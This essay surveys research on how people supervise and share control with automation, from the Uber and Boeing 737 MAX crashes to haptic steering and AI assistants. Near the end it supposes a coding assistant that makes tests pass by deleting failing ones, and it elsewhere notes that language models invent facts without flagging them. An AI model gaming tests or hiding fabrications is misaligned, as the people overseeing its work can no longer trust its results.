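Researchers worried about supervisory jobs long before self-driving cars. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. The operator in the fatal Uber crash had such a job. The crash killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

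According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the category, it discarded her earlier path, so it failed to predict where she was going. When it finally detected an imminent collision, a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed emergency braking for one second. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

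The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Both judgments fit Bainbridge's argument. The operator chose to use her phone, but Uber had made safety depend on one person watching a car that usually drove well without her. Norman's point applies too, because the software kept changing its classification for several seconds and gave the operator no sign of this until it was too late.

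In 2017, Frank Flemisch and colleagues called the wider danger the "unsafe valley". They adapted the name from the "uncanny valley" in robotics, the unease people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. The unsafe valley lies between levels 2 and 3 on the driving automation scale of the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3, conditional automation, the car also watches the road, and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. A car between these levels drives well enough for people to stop watching the road, but it still needs them to watch.

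Some invented numbers show how a better machine can make the combination less safe. Suppose that the driver catches fewer failures as they become rarer:

| Failures per million km that need the driver | Share the driver catches | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

Between the first row and the second, the machine becomes five times as reliable, yet uncaught failures rise from 1 to 4. They fall below 1 only when the machine can drive almost without the driver. Whether real cars follow such a curve depends on how fast the driver's attention declines. Flemisch and colleagues offered the valley as a first sketch.

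A manufacturer can try to avoid the valley by keeping the driver involved or by giving the car a safe response. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) mentions the minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the automation prevents the worst outcome until the driver can take over again.

### Watching AI agents

Office work with AI agents has revived the monitoring problem. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who watch AI agents work and step in when something goes wrong. The argument only partly fits office work. Sudden takeovers matter less than they do in a car, because someone reviewing a contract drafted by an agent can often spend an hour on it. But the reviewer may still have to judge work they could not have done as well themselves.

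*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling such a reviewer a "human in the loop". The output of a decision system, such as one that screens loan applications, usually doesn't return to the source of its information, so there is no real loop, and the phrase therefore reveals little about what the person sees or can change. Organisations also have a reason to mention a human reviewer, however little that person does, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

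Wilson and colleagues propose to study how often reviewers override AI systems, but they report no new experiment. The rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides the system may be inattentive, or the system may have been right every time. Researchers could tell which by planting known errors, though Bainbridge warned that artificially frequent failures would make operators distrust the machine.

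### What are levels still good for?

Levels of automation specify what a machine can do. Flemisch and colleagues consider them valuable to engineers but not clear enough for users, who experience modes and the transitions between them. A car with a higher level of automation can offer more modes, which gives its driver more chances to be wrong about which one is active. A manufacturer that states only the level therefore leaves out much of what the driver needs to know.

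Complex systems may not fit on a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had adopted rigid levels and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and these combinations have no single order. The 2016 version of SAE's scale leaves out lane-keeping assistance, even though such a system shares in the steering. Levels can still help a regulator state who must watch the road, but they are a weak basis for predicting how well people will do so.

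These difficulties led several researchers to shift their focus from dividing tasks between people and machines to helping them cooperate. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected what critics call the substitution myth, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They wanted designers to ask how to make automation an effective "team player" instead of asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou object that this advice doesn't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function, and that it is vague and therefore hard to test.

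They are right that someone still has to decide which functions to automate. But that decision leaves much of the design undone, as Jamieson and Skraaning found when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation.

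## What does it mean to treat a person and a machine as one cognitive system?

Dividing tasks between a crew and its machines does not determine how they will work together. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that designers begin with that question. They argued for a new field, cognitive systems engineering, which would study people and machines together as a "joint cognitive system" before asking what each contributes.

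### From interaction to co-agency

According to Gersh, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the field responded to two changes in the workplace. Computers had moved out of the machine room, so ordinary people had to be able to use them, and teams of technicians were running dangerous systems that computers increasingly controlled.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and change what it does. His 2005 book with Hollnagel, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, has a broader definition. According to Bade's review, *Cognitive systems* (2008), a system now only has to modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "anti-entropic" ends, which means maintaining order where things would otherwise drift into disorder, such as keeping a car in its lane.

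The definition no longer includes knowledge or planning, so an analyst can apply it without settling what happens inside the system. A thermostat probably doesn't qualify because it follows the same rule every winter. A driver does, and so does a driver with a simple lane-keeping system, even if the machine never learns anything, because the driver learns on which roads it disengages and allows for that. A whole organisation can also qualify.

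The 2005 book replaces "interaction" with "co-agency", which shifts the focus from what passes between person and machine to what they achieve together. In a car, for example, researchers would study whether it stays in its lane when the markings disappear, rather than how quickly the driver notices a warning light. The driver might keep the car in its lane without seeing the light, because they feel the wheel go slack.

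Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish two roles for a machine. An amplifier extends what the operator can do, adding to the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. An interpreter handles all communication between the operator and the process, so the operator comes to know the display better than the process itself. They wanted amplifiers, and warned that more sophisticated computers tend to become interpreters. An AI assistant that summarises patient records is an interpreter almost by design. The doctor saves an hour of reading but can't see what the summary left out. Since nobody can read everything, a realistic aim is to let the doctor quickly check each sentence of the summary against the original record.

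### Four modes of control

A joint system can have more or less control over its situation. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model divides this range into four modes, illustrated here with a driver in heavy rain.

| Mode | What guides the next action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Almost nothing; the choice is close to random | The lane-keeping system cuts out, and the driver brakes, swerves and jabs at buttons |
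| Opportunistic | Whatever stands out at that moment | The driver follows the tail lights of the lorry ahead without knowing where it is going |
| Tactical | A known rule or procedure | The driver slows down, leaves a larger gap and switches the system back on when the markings reappear |
| Strategic | Longer-term goals | The driver has seen the forecast, left early and picked a road with good markings |

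The mode depends largely on how much time people think they have and how well they understand what is happening. A machine can therefore shift its user to a higher or lower mode in the table. A warning of roadworks ten minutes ahead gives a driver time to plan, whereas a sudden demand to take the wheel can leave a driver who was calmly planning the journey without any plan.

Hollnagel expected teams to move through the modes in order, without jumping from strategic to scrambled. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton put teams in a simulated energy distribution system. Observers could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the four modes, and the teams changed modes in the expected order. This result supports the model as a description of teams, but it doesn't show that designing to keep people in the strategic mode reduces accidents. A more sudden emergency might also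 still produce a jump.

### A consultant or a resource?

Woods's 1985 article is mostly about a hypothetical "computer consultant", modelled on the expert systems of the time. The user starts a session, and the machine prompts the user for data, offers a solution and perhaps justifies it. The user accepts or rejects the solution. Woods observed that the designers of such a machine use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. The person fetches data and filters out bad answers, but has little part in solving the problem.

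Filtering is hard to do well. Woods quotes a complaint about software that laid out integrated circuits by itself but sometimes left five wires unconnected. The engineer was supposed to connect them but didn't know why the program had put anything where it had, and so had to rethink the entire problem.

The user is also in what Woods calls a responsibility-authority double bind. They are responsible for the outcome, but their only practical choices are to accept or reject the machine's answer. Some users always find a reason to reject it. Others never overrule it, because the consequences for them would be too severe if they did so and were wrong. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid this bind, since they usually hand over authority and responsibility together.

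Woods proposed judging the person and machine by their joint performance, which should exceed what either could achieve alone. His work with Robert Sorkin showed why a better machine may not improve that performance. They modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then decides whether the alarm is real. Joint performance depended heavily on how readily the monitor raised an alarm and how busy the person was.

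For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 hospital patients are deteriorating and that the nurses have time to check 50 alerts. A strict monitor raises 29 alerts and flags 9 of the 10 patients. The nurses check every alert and find all 9. A more lenient monitor flags all 10 patients but raises 200 alerts. If the nurses check 50 of these at random, they will find only two or three of the patients, so the ward does much worse with the lenient monitor.

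Woods looked for a better kind of advice in studies by James Alty and Mike Coombs of people who consulted human experts on computing. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that only resembled the real one. In the better sessions, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a machine should be a resource for the person solving the problem. It might criticise the user's plan, point out side effects or answer questions such as "What would happen if I did this?"

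In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians using an expert system, a machine consultant of the kind Woods had criticised, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The machine directed the diagnosis, while the technicians took measurements and entered the results. Sessions often departed from what the system's builders had planned, for instance because a technician misread an instruction or met a condition that the rules didn't cover. Technicians who passively followed the machine spent more time on unproductive lines of inquiry and reached more dead ends than those who formed their own idea of the fault and redirected the machine when it went off track. However, the technicians weren't randomly assigned to be active or passive, so the active ones may have done better because they knew more about the device.

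*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics*, gives a later example of a machine as a resource, from work by Emilie Roth and another team on scheduling military transport. Changing circumstances, including new priorities from the commander, usually made the computer's schedules obsolete. When planners could adjust the settings behind the schedules and add their own, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

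### What joint activity requires

A resource still has to coordinate with its user. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, as when a lane-keeping system shows its planned path on the windscreen. Directability means users can easily redirect the machine when they see a need, for example by pushing lightly on the wheel.

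Christoffersen and Woods also claim that many joint systems perform adequately only because people make up for uncommunicative machines. A talk by Nash (2024) to engineers who keep online services running offers some support. Nash analysed 189 reports of incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. That figure probably overstates how often people are needed, since faults that software repairs by itself are less likely to be reported.

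Coordination in human teams gives a fuller list of requirements. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who coordinate with one another. They name four requirements:

- The participants make a "Basic Compact", an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together and to give notice before dropping out. A driver who turns on the hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital is telling others not to expect normal driving.
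- Each can predict reasonably well what the others will do.
- Each can redirect the others when conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share.

Common ground takes work even among people with good technology. During an army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a critical event appear on a large shared display. Everyone had access to the same information, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned to check.

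The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent must honour the compact, model its partners' intentions, be predictable and accept direction. It must show its status and intentions, and interpret others' signals. It must also negotiate goals, treat plans as open to revision, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

Some of these demands conflict. An agent that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, so the user may hesitate to adapt in return. Directing attention also has a downside, because a machine with a fixed alarm threshold usually alerts the user too early and too often, or too late.

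Klein and colleagues thought that machines might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Part of that comparison is now out of date, because language models handle loosely worded instructions far better than the agents of 2004 did. But a model that invents a fact often fails to signal the error, and warning teammates of a problem is a basic duty in a team.

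### Fourteen design heuristics

Designers can't easily check a product against a phrase like "common ground", so *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb, grouped by five things a team has to do.

| Function | What the heuristics demand |
|---|---|
| Event detection | Signals that users can notice and tell apart; data arranged so that unusual events form a visible pattern |
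| Sensemaking | Displays that match the complexity and uncertainty of the situation; current data shown with past values and expectations |
| Adaptability | Machines that are no more assertive than necessary; people who can take full control; people who can raise or lower their involvement at the pace of the work |
| Perspective-shifting | The big picture and the details at the same time; easy movement between viewpoints |
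| Coordination | Explanations of how the machine works in general; explanations of each decision; clear modes and mode changes; predictable behaviour; signs of where the machine is out of step with the world |

Jalaeian and colleagues began with requirements from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners used a preliminary version of the heuristics to evaluate five designs, and the researchers then revised it. Thirteen other practitioners applied the revised version to two technologies each. They rated every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained their ratings and commented on the wording. The researchers revised the heuristics again in response.

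This process tested whether practitioners could understand and use the heuristics, but not whether people work better with a design that satisfies them. Jalaeian and colleagues say this still needs to be evaluated. Until it is, the heuristics are a checklist for finding problems, and a high score is weak evidence that a product is safe.

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an AI coding assistant to find out why the checkout page is slow.

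**Assertiveness.** The assistant could display the time each step takes, highlight a slow database query, recommend a fix, or install the fix itself. Jalaeian and colleagues count any software that filters information or draws an inference as at least moderately assertive, so an AI assistant can't be entirely neutral. They advise designers to weigh the danger of a misleading interruption before choosing a stronger form. Nolan (2023) similarly advises that tools for engineers who run software should summarise, let people explore the details, and avoid strongly suggesting a cause. But if the assistant is nearly always right, this restraint makes the engineer waste time rediscovering what it had already found. A firm recommendation makes much more sense for a change the engineer can undo in a minute than for one that could corrupt customers' orders.

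**Involvement.** The engineer should be able to take over the payment code, leave the page layout to the assistant and change this division later. If the assistant produces forty changes a day and a manager expects the engineer to approve them all, the engineer becomes responsible for code they have no time to read. Because a better screen won't solve this, the manager has to set deadlines that the team could meet without using the assistant at full capacity.

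**Misalignment.** The assistant may have worked from an old description of the database, and its fix would be correct if the database hadn't changed. It can't report the problem because it has no information about the change. Under the heuristic, the display should reveal such errors even when the machine can't detect them, but no designer can guarantee that. A designer can, however, list the files the assistant used, with their dates, beside the current versions. The engineer may then spot the mismatch, provided they know the database well enough. Bainbridge's problem therefore returns if the assistant is the better programmer and the error is subtle.

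### More than one person and one machine

Most examples so far have one user and one device. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticizes standard models of human-automation interaction for being limited to the same case, while wildfires and pandemics involve many teams and many machines. An emergency dispatcher, for instance, coordinates with other dispatchers and with ambulance drivers, each of whom sees a different part of the situation.

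The article makes this objection to Fitts's list and the levels of automation, and treats joint cognitive systems as part of the remedy. Hollnagel and Woods's unit may include any number of people and machines, so an analyst can widen it to cover the whole dispatch service. A related theory, distributed cognition, began with such a case. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship, the USS Palau, where ten people used charts and instruments to fix the ship's position. No one person determined its course. Hutchins concluded that the computation took place across the people, their tools and their surroundings. He traced how information moved between them, whereas Hollnagel and Woods focus more on what the whole system achieves.

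Large teams also reorganise themselves. Field researchers found that crews on US aircraft carriers shift from a formal hierarchy to flatter, informal arrangements when conditions demand it, without anyone planning it. A machine designed to report to one fixed supervisor could hinder such a shift. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, by Wei Xu, similarly describes people and multiple AI agents as a "human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem".

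Widening the unit answers the objection in principle but makes the analysis harder. A dispatch service depends on hospitals, telephone networks and road repairs, and the theory has no firm rule for where the system ends. The analyst has to draw the boundary to suit the question, and two analysts may reasonably draw it differently.

### Who is responsible?

An analyst can study a person and a machine as one system without holding them jointly responsible, just as an accident investigator can study a whole airline and still name the manager who cancelled the training. Without this distinction, it may seem that neither the driver nor the car is to blame for a crash, and a company could welcome that vagueness.

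The joint view can even make responsibility clearer. Woods's double bind describes people who are blamed without having real control. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that because people are always responsible for what the system does, they must be able to take full control. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought it, before two crashes that killed 346 people.

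The case supports their demand for control but casts doubt on their premise. The pilots tried to take control and couldn't, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible just because they were in the cockpit. When a design denies the operator effective control, more of the responsibility should fall on those who designed, approved and sold it.

### Tool or teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, rejects the idea, implied by the term "team player", that a machine is a member of the team. *HC-HAII* reports that critics such as Shneiderman worry that the teammate metaphor will mislead developers into building systems people can't control. He prefers powerful tools that leave people clearly in charge. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack what people expect of a teammate, including humanlike mental models and a sense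 of self. A robot can't put the team's interests before its own if it has no interests of its own. Groom and Nass recommended designing robots to complement people instead of imitating them.

The other side starts from what the work requires. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues center design on interdependence, the ways each party relies on the other. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that a more intelligent machine needs more collaborative skill. This is plausible, because a machine that does more of the work affects more of what its partners are doing. An assistant that rewrites half a program, for example, needs to know what its user plans to do.

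The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming takes a middle position. It uses the idea of a team to study coordination without treating machines as equivalent to people, and it says people should stay in charge.

Much of this dispute is about a word, since both sides want users to be able to see what the machine is doing and overrule it. But the metaphor can still lead a designer to make different choices.

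| Design choice | As a tool | As a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an action | Acts when a person asks | May act first and then report |
| A doubtful instruction | Carries it out or shows an error | May question the goal and suggest another |
| Information about the user | Uses deliberate commands and settings | May infer intentions, tiredness or mood |
| Adaptation | Stays the same until the user changes a setting | Adjusts to the user's habits |
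| Presentation | Controls, status displays and logs | Conversation, perhaps with a name and a voice |

A designer can choose between the columns separately for each row. Shneiderman's warning applies most clearly to the last row, since a friendly voice can suggest understanding or concern that the machine lacks, and does little to help the user control it. The case for a teammate is most convincing when it is unclear what the user wants. If an engineer tells a coding assistant to make all the tests pass, the quickest way may be to delete the tests that fail. A good assistant would ask whether the engineer wants that or a repair to the code, and it could ask in a plain dialogue box, without a name or voice.

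## How can a person and an automated system share control?

A machine and its user sometimes get in each other's way, whether designers think of the machine as a tool or a teammate. The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc based his account of cooperation on this interference. By his definition, two agents cooperate if they meet two minimal conditions. First, each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to manage that interference to help the other's work or their common task.

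Hoc's definition doesn't require a shared goal or any feeling of partnership, so an engineer can apply it to a program by checking whether the program detects interference and responds to it. Hoc accepted that one side might meet the conditions more fully than the other. With a basic lane-keeping motor, the driver does all the adjusting, so the pair barely cooperates by his definition.

### Knowing how to cooperate

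Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, drew on air traffic control to name three conditions for a cooperative decision aid. It needs enough know-how to solve problems by itself, the know-how to cooperate, and an organisation in which both person and machine have a role. Marie-Pierre Lemoine (later Pacaux-Lemoine) went on to distinguish know-how-to-operate from know-how-to-cooperate.

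A program has know-how-to-operate if it can detect that two aircraft will pass too close to each other and work out a turn that keeps them apart. But if the controller is about to send a third aircraft through the same airspace, the turn would create a new conflict. A program that also had the know-how to cooperate would show the controller the turn before sending it, take account of the controller's plan, and either find another turn or leave the pair to the controller.

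To share control, a person and an automated system both need what Hoc called a common frame of reference, which is similar to common ground. In air traffic control, it covers the traffic and each other's plans. In a simulator, researchers recorded two radar controllers handling heavy traffic in one sector. Building and updating this common frame of reference was a crucial part of the controllers' cooperation, and it helped them detect and resolve interference without having to discuss it. If a program can't follow their conversation, the controllers have to enter their plans into it, which takes time they may not have.

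Hoc also separated cooperation in action, where agents deal with interference as it arises, from cooperation in planning, where they settle goals and roles. Most research on shared steering is about cooperation in action.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

Sheridan and Verplank, who devised the ten levels of automation, also distinguished between sharing control, in which a person and a computer work on a task at the same time, and trading control, in which they take turns.

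| Arrangement | What the driver does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Steers | Steers at the same time, through the same wheel |
| Traded control | Steers, then hands over and later takes back | Steers during its turn |
| Supervisory control | Sets the speed and destination, and monitors | Runs the inner loop of measuring and correcting |

Traded and supervisory control overlap, because a driver usually supervises the machine while it has control. One car can also combine several arrangements. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a driver who shares the steering with a motor but has handed control of speed to adaptive cruise control. Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, but the car takes over without the driver's permission.

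Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. De Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, follow Sheridan and Verplank and include machines that extend what a person can do, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink exclude these machines and call control shared only if the person or the machine could also do the task alone in the right conditions. This narrower definition covers the harder design problem, because the machine could replace the driver.

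### The rider and the horse

The NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) describes an imaginary cyclist in a crowded park who is late for an appointment. He has to stop whenever he wants to read his map, but a mounted policeman can look around as he rides because his horse avoids the trees and people by itself.

A rider using a tight rein directs the horse closely. If the rider loosens the reins, the horse chooses its own path while the rider does something else, but the rider can still feel what the horse is doing and correct it. Either can prompt a change in control. The rider can shorten the reins, and a horse that is unsure of the way may slow down and try to get the rider's attention.

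Flemisch and colleagues suggest a control stick with force feedback as a first technical version. A firmer grip would give the driver the lead, and a lighter one would leave more to the vehicle. The driver would feel through the stick where the vehicle was heading, and if the driver became incapacitated, the vehicle would bring itself to a safe state. The report leaves open whether tight and loose rein should be separate modes or the ends of a continuous scale, and whether driver and vehicle should ever contribute equally or the stick should tip the lead to one side like a seesaw. Tipping the lead would make it easier for drivers to tell who has it.

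De Winter objects that riding is difficult and dangerous, and that the horse metaphor doesn't show how to build such a car. The first objection is fair, although Flemisch and colleagues had already warned that riding takes substantial training and that horses need constant vigilance. A rider may also spend months getting to know a horse, and a carmaker can't expect that of someone who rents a car for the weekend.

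### Two torques on one wheel

Haptic shared control puts part of this idea into a steering wheel. "Haptic" means that the driver receives information by touch. The driver and a motor both apply torque (turning force) to the wheel, which responds to the sum of the two. In its simplest form, the motor's torque is

T_machine = K × e

Here K is the gain, and e is how far the computer predicts the car will be from the middle of the lane at, for example, one second from now.

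As an invented example, suppose K is 2 newton-metres per metre and the driver moves half a metre left to make room for a cyclist. The motor pushes back with 1 newton-metre, roughly the pull of a half-kilogram weight hung from the rim. If we ignore the wheel's own tendency to straighten, the driver can hold the new position with 1 newton-metre and move further left with 1.5. If the engineers double K, the motor pushes back with 2 newton-metres, and a driver who still applies 1.5 drifts back towards the cyclist.

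Engineers can cap the motor's torque so that any driver can override the machine. The gain determines how tiring this is.

The direction of the push on the steering wheel shows the driver where the machine would steer, and its strength shows how large an error the machine has computed. The driver can feel this without looking at a display and can respond by reflex. If a driver always resists at the same bend, the machine can also use those corrections to adjust its path there.

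Engineers can also change how stiffly the wheel resists when the driver departs from the machine's target steering angle. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, call this the level of haptic authority. A higher level improves performance but also increases torque conflicts and makes drivers less willing to accept the system.

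### Does guidance make drivers dependent?

In an early set of simulator experiments, 11 people followed a path at least 30% more accurately when a motor in the steering wheel helped them steer. But the motor couldn't detect some of the obstacles in the path, and de Winter and Dodou note that participants hit more of those obstacles with the motor's help than without it.

They also had a more general worry, based on research into how people learn movements. When a robot repeatedly pushes someone's arm sideways, the person learns to compensate. If the robot suddenly stops, the arm swings in the opposite direction. In another experiment, people learned to move a lever to a target they couldn't see. One group practiced with a physical block that stopped the lever at the right place in 83% of trials, while a second group had the block in half the trials at first and 16% by the end. Without the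 block, the first group did worse than the second, especially after a night's sleep.

De Winter and Dodou concluded that a system should help drivers only when their driving leaves an acceptable range. They argued that anyone who only wants accurate routine driving should automate it fully, and that shared control can leave a driver unsure whether to follow the system's push or resist it.

De Winter then worked with Petermeijer and Abbink, a leading advocate of shared control, to test the issue in a 2015 experiment. Thirty-two people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h along an empty road, once with each of five kinds of support. The researchers switched the support off without warning shortly before a bend near the end of each drive.

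| Steering support | Average distance from the middle of the lane | Average largest distance after the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the predicted error exceeds 0.5 m | 0.21 m | 0.46 m |
| Starts at 0.5 m and continues until the error is below 0.1 m | 0.19 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, with double the gain | 0.14 m | 0.68 m |

Continuous support made drivers more accurate while it lasted and less accurate just after it stopped. The drop in accuracy was short-lived, and support that came on only for large errors did not cause it. These results agree with de Winter and Dodou's prediction. But drivers were more satisfied with gentle continuous support than with the simpler on-off version, which some found annoying and hard to interpret.

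The researchers argued that the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous support. Drivers who had the strongest support came within 3.7 seconds of crossing a line after it was switched off, whereas unaided drivers had come within 2.5 seconds during the main part of the drive. This comparison is misleading because the 2.5 seconds is the minimum over more than 10 km, while the 3.7 seconds is the minimum over less than 400 m. In the same bend, the unaided drivers' minimum averaged 5.2 seconds, so the after-effect reduced the safety margin by about 30%.

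The experiment also shows what the driver contributed. The gentle continuous system would have averaged 0.29 m from the middle of the lane if the driver's hands were off the wheel. Unaided drivers averaged 0.23 m, and the two together averaged 0.16 m, better than either alone. At double the gain, the system alone would have averaged 0.16 m and the two together averaged 0.14 m, so the driver added very little. Some drivers resisted the stronger system, while others almost let go of the wheel.

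Each drive lasted only about seven minutes, and the participants knew that the support might fail. The results therefore provide little evidence about drivers who have trusted such a system for years.

### Should drivers share control or trade it?

The three researchers disagreed about what to conclude, and de Winter and colleagues set out both sides. Abbink argues for shared control because it keeps the driver involved, citing a 2008 simulator experiment in which a sensor failed silently just before a bend. Every driver who had handed over the steering left the road, while those who had shared it stayed in their lane. De Winter replies that this combination of failures is rare, and that investigators study real failures so that engineers can remove them.

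De Winter's best evidence for traded control comes from emergencies. In a 2020 simulator experiment, an automatic system steered around a pedestrian. When the system disconnected the steering wheel and steered alone, the driver couldn't interfere with the manoeuvre. When the system and the driver shared the wheel, a substantial number of collisions occurred even though the automation worked as intended. But the researchers also programmed the automation to steer into oncoming traffic. A system strong enough to stop the driver from steering badly could also be too strong for the driver to override.

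Shared control may also lead people to drive faster. In a 2017 simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with steering support and 106 km/h without it. The extra speed could offset some of the safety gained from better lane keeping.

By the end of the debate, the three agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This fits the experiments reasonably well. A driver's hand on the wheel adds little on an empty motorway, where the machine rarely needs correcting, but drivers often have good reason to depart from the machine's path on a road with cyclists and faded markings. Abbink would also have drivers share control until the manufacturer takes responsibility for crashes, and only then let them hand it over.

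### Arbitration and adaptive automation

Sharing a steering wheel works badly when the driver and the automated system steer in opposite directions. If the driver steers left around a box in the road while the system steers right, their combined torque may take the car straight into the box. Arbitration is the process that determines which action prevails.

A designer can give control to whichever of the driver and the machine applies more torque, have the machine always give way to the driver, or have it predict what the driver wants and change its own plan. De Winter and Dodou doubt that machines can negotiate as people do, and de Winter adds that no prediction of a driver's intentions will be perfect. Giving way to the driver is the simplest rule and the easiest to learn, but it fails if the driver hasn't seen an obstacle.

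Adaptive automation needs a signal for when to change the machine's share of control. *Cooperation between humans and machines* describes an early experiment in air traffic control that used workload to help allocate tasks between controller and machine. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* estimates an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data and adapts the assistance accordingly. Zwaan and colleagues propose two ways of varying the steering wheel's stiffness while the car is moving.

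In the 2015 experiment, drivers with continuous support who pushed against the motor just before the support switched off tended to stray further towards the inside of the bend afterwards. This suggests that a car could use the driver's opposing torque as another signal and withdraw its help more gradually.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a gradual transfer of control from automation to the driver. Thirty participants used both an ordinary handover and one with haptic shared control. With shared control, their paths varied less, but they passed closer to obstacles. Torque conflicts between driver and system were greater in urgent takeovers.

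In their 2026 project plan, Flemisch and colleagues extend the problem beyond a single car and propose to use game theory to model cooperation between drivers, automated cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They think thirty years of research have made shared and cooperative control mature enough to build successfully, but the project has only just begun and has no results of its own to support this.

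### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2012, Frank Flemisch and several colleagues proposed that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match when a person shares control with any machine. Ability means having the skill and means to do something, and authority means being allowed to do it. Control is actual influence over what happens, and responsibility is having to answer for it. An agent shouldn't have authority to do what it can't do well, and nobody should be responsible for something they have no authority or ability to control.

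The Boeing 737 MAX broke this rule. Its MCAS software kept pushing the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS was meant to counter the engines' tendency to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres.

The 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the single sensor MCAS relied on was wrong by about 21 degrees. The software therefore lowered the nose although the aircraft was flying normally. The captain raised it again with the switches on his control column, but MCAS could restart a few seconds after each correction. The crew countered it more than 20 times. Then the captain handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

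MCAS had the authority to move the stabiliser repeatedly but could not detect a faulty sensor. The pilots were responsible for the flight and had the formal authority to take control, with switches that would have cut power to the stabiliser motor. But they lacked the knowledge they needed to use that authority. Their manuals didn't mention MCAS, and on this aircraft pulling back on the column did not stop it, although that would have stopped other automatic trim.

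Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing therefore overestimated how well the crews it relied on could respond.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond, but this did not prevent a second crash. According to Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the electric trim in March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. The power later came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and 157 people died. The American board agreed that MCAS was a cause but said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at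 take-off thrust. Even if that criticism is right, a design that leaves a crew seconds to find and use a rarely practised control gives them much less authority than it appears to.

### Can these methods work without a steering wheel?

When a driver and a machine share a steering wheel, both act on the same quantity, the machine can measure the error, and the driver can feel at once when the two disagree. Writing a report or planning a project has none of these features. An AI assistant has no scale for how good a paragraph is, so it can't make its suggestions stronger in proportion to the writer's error.

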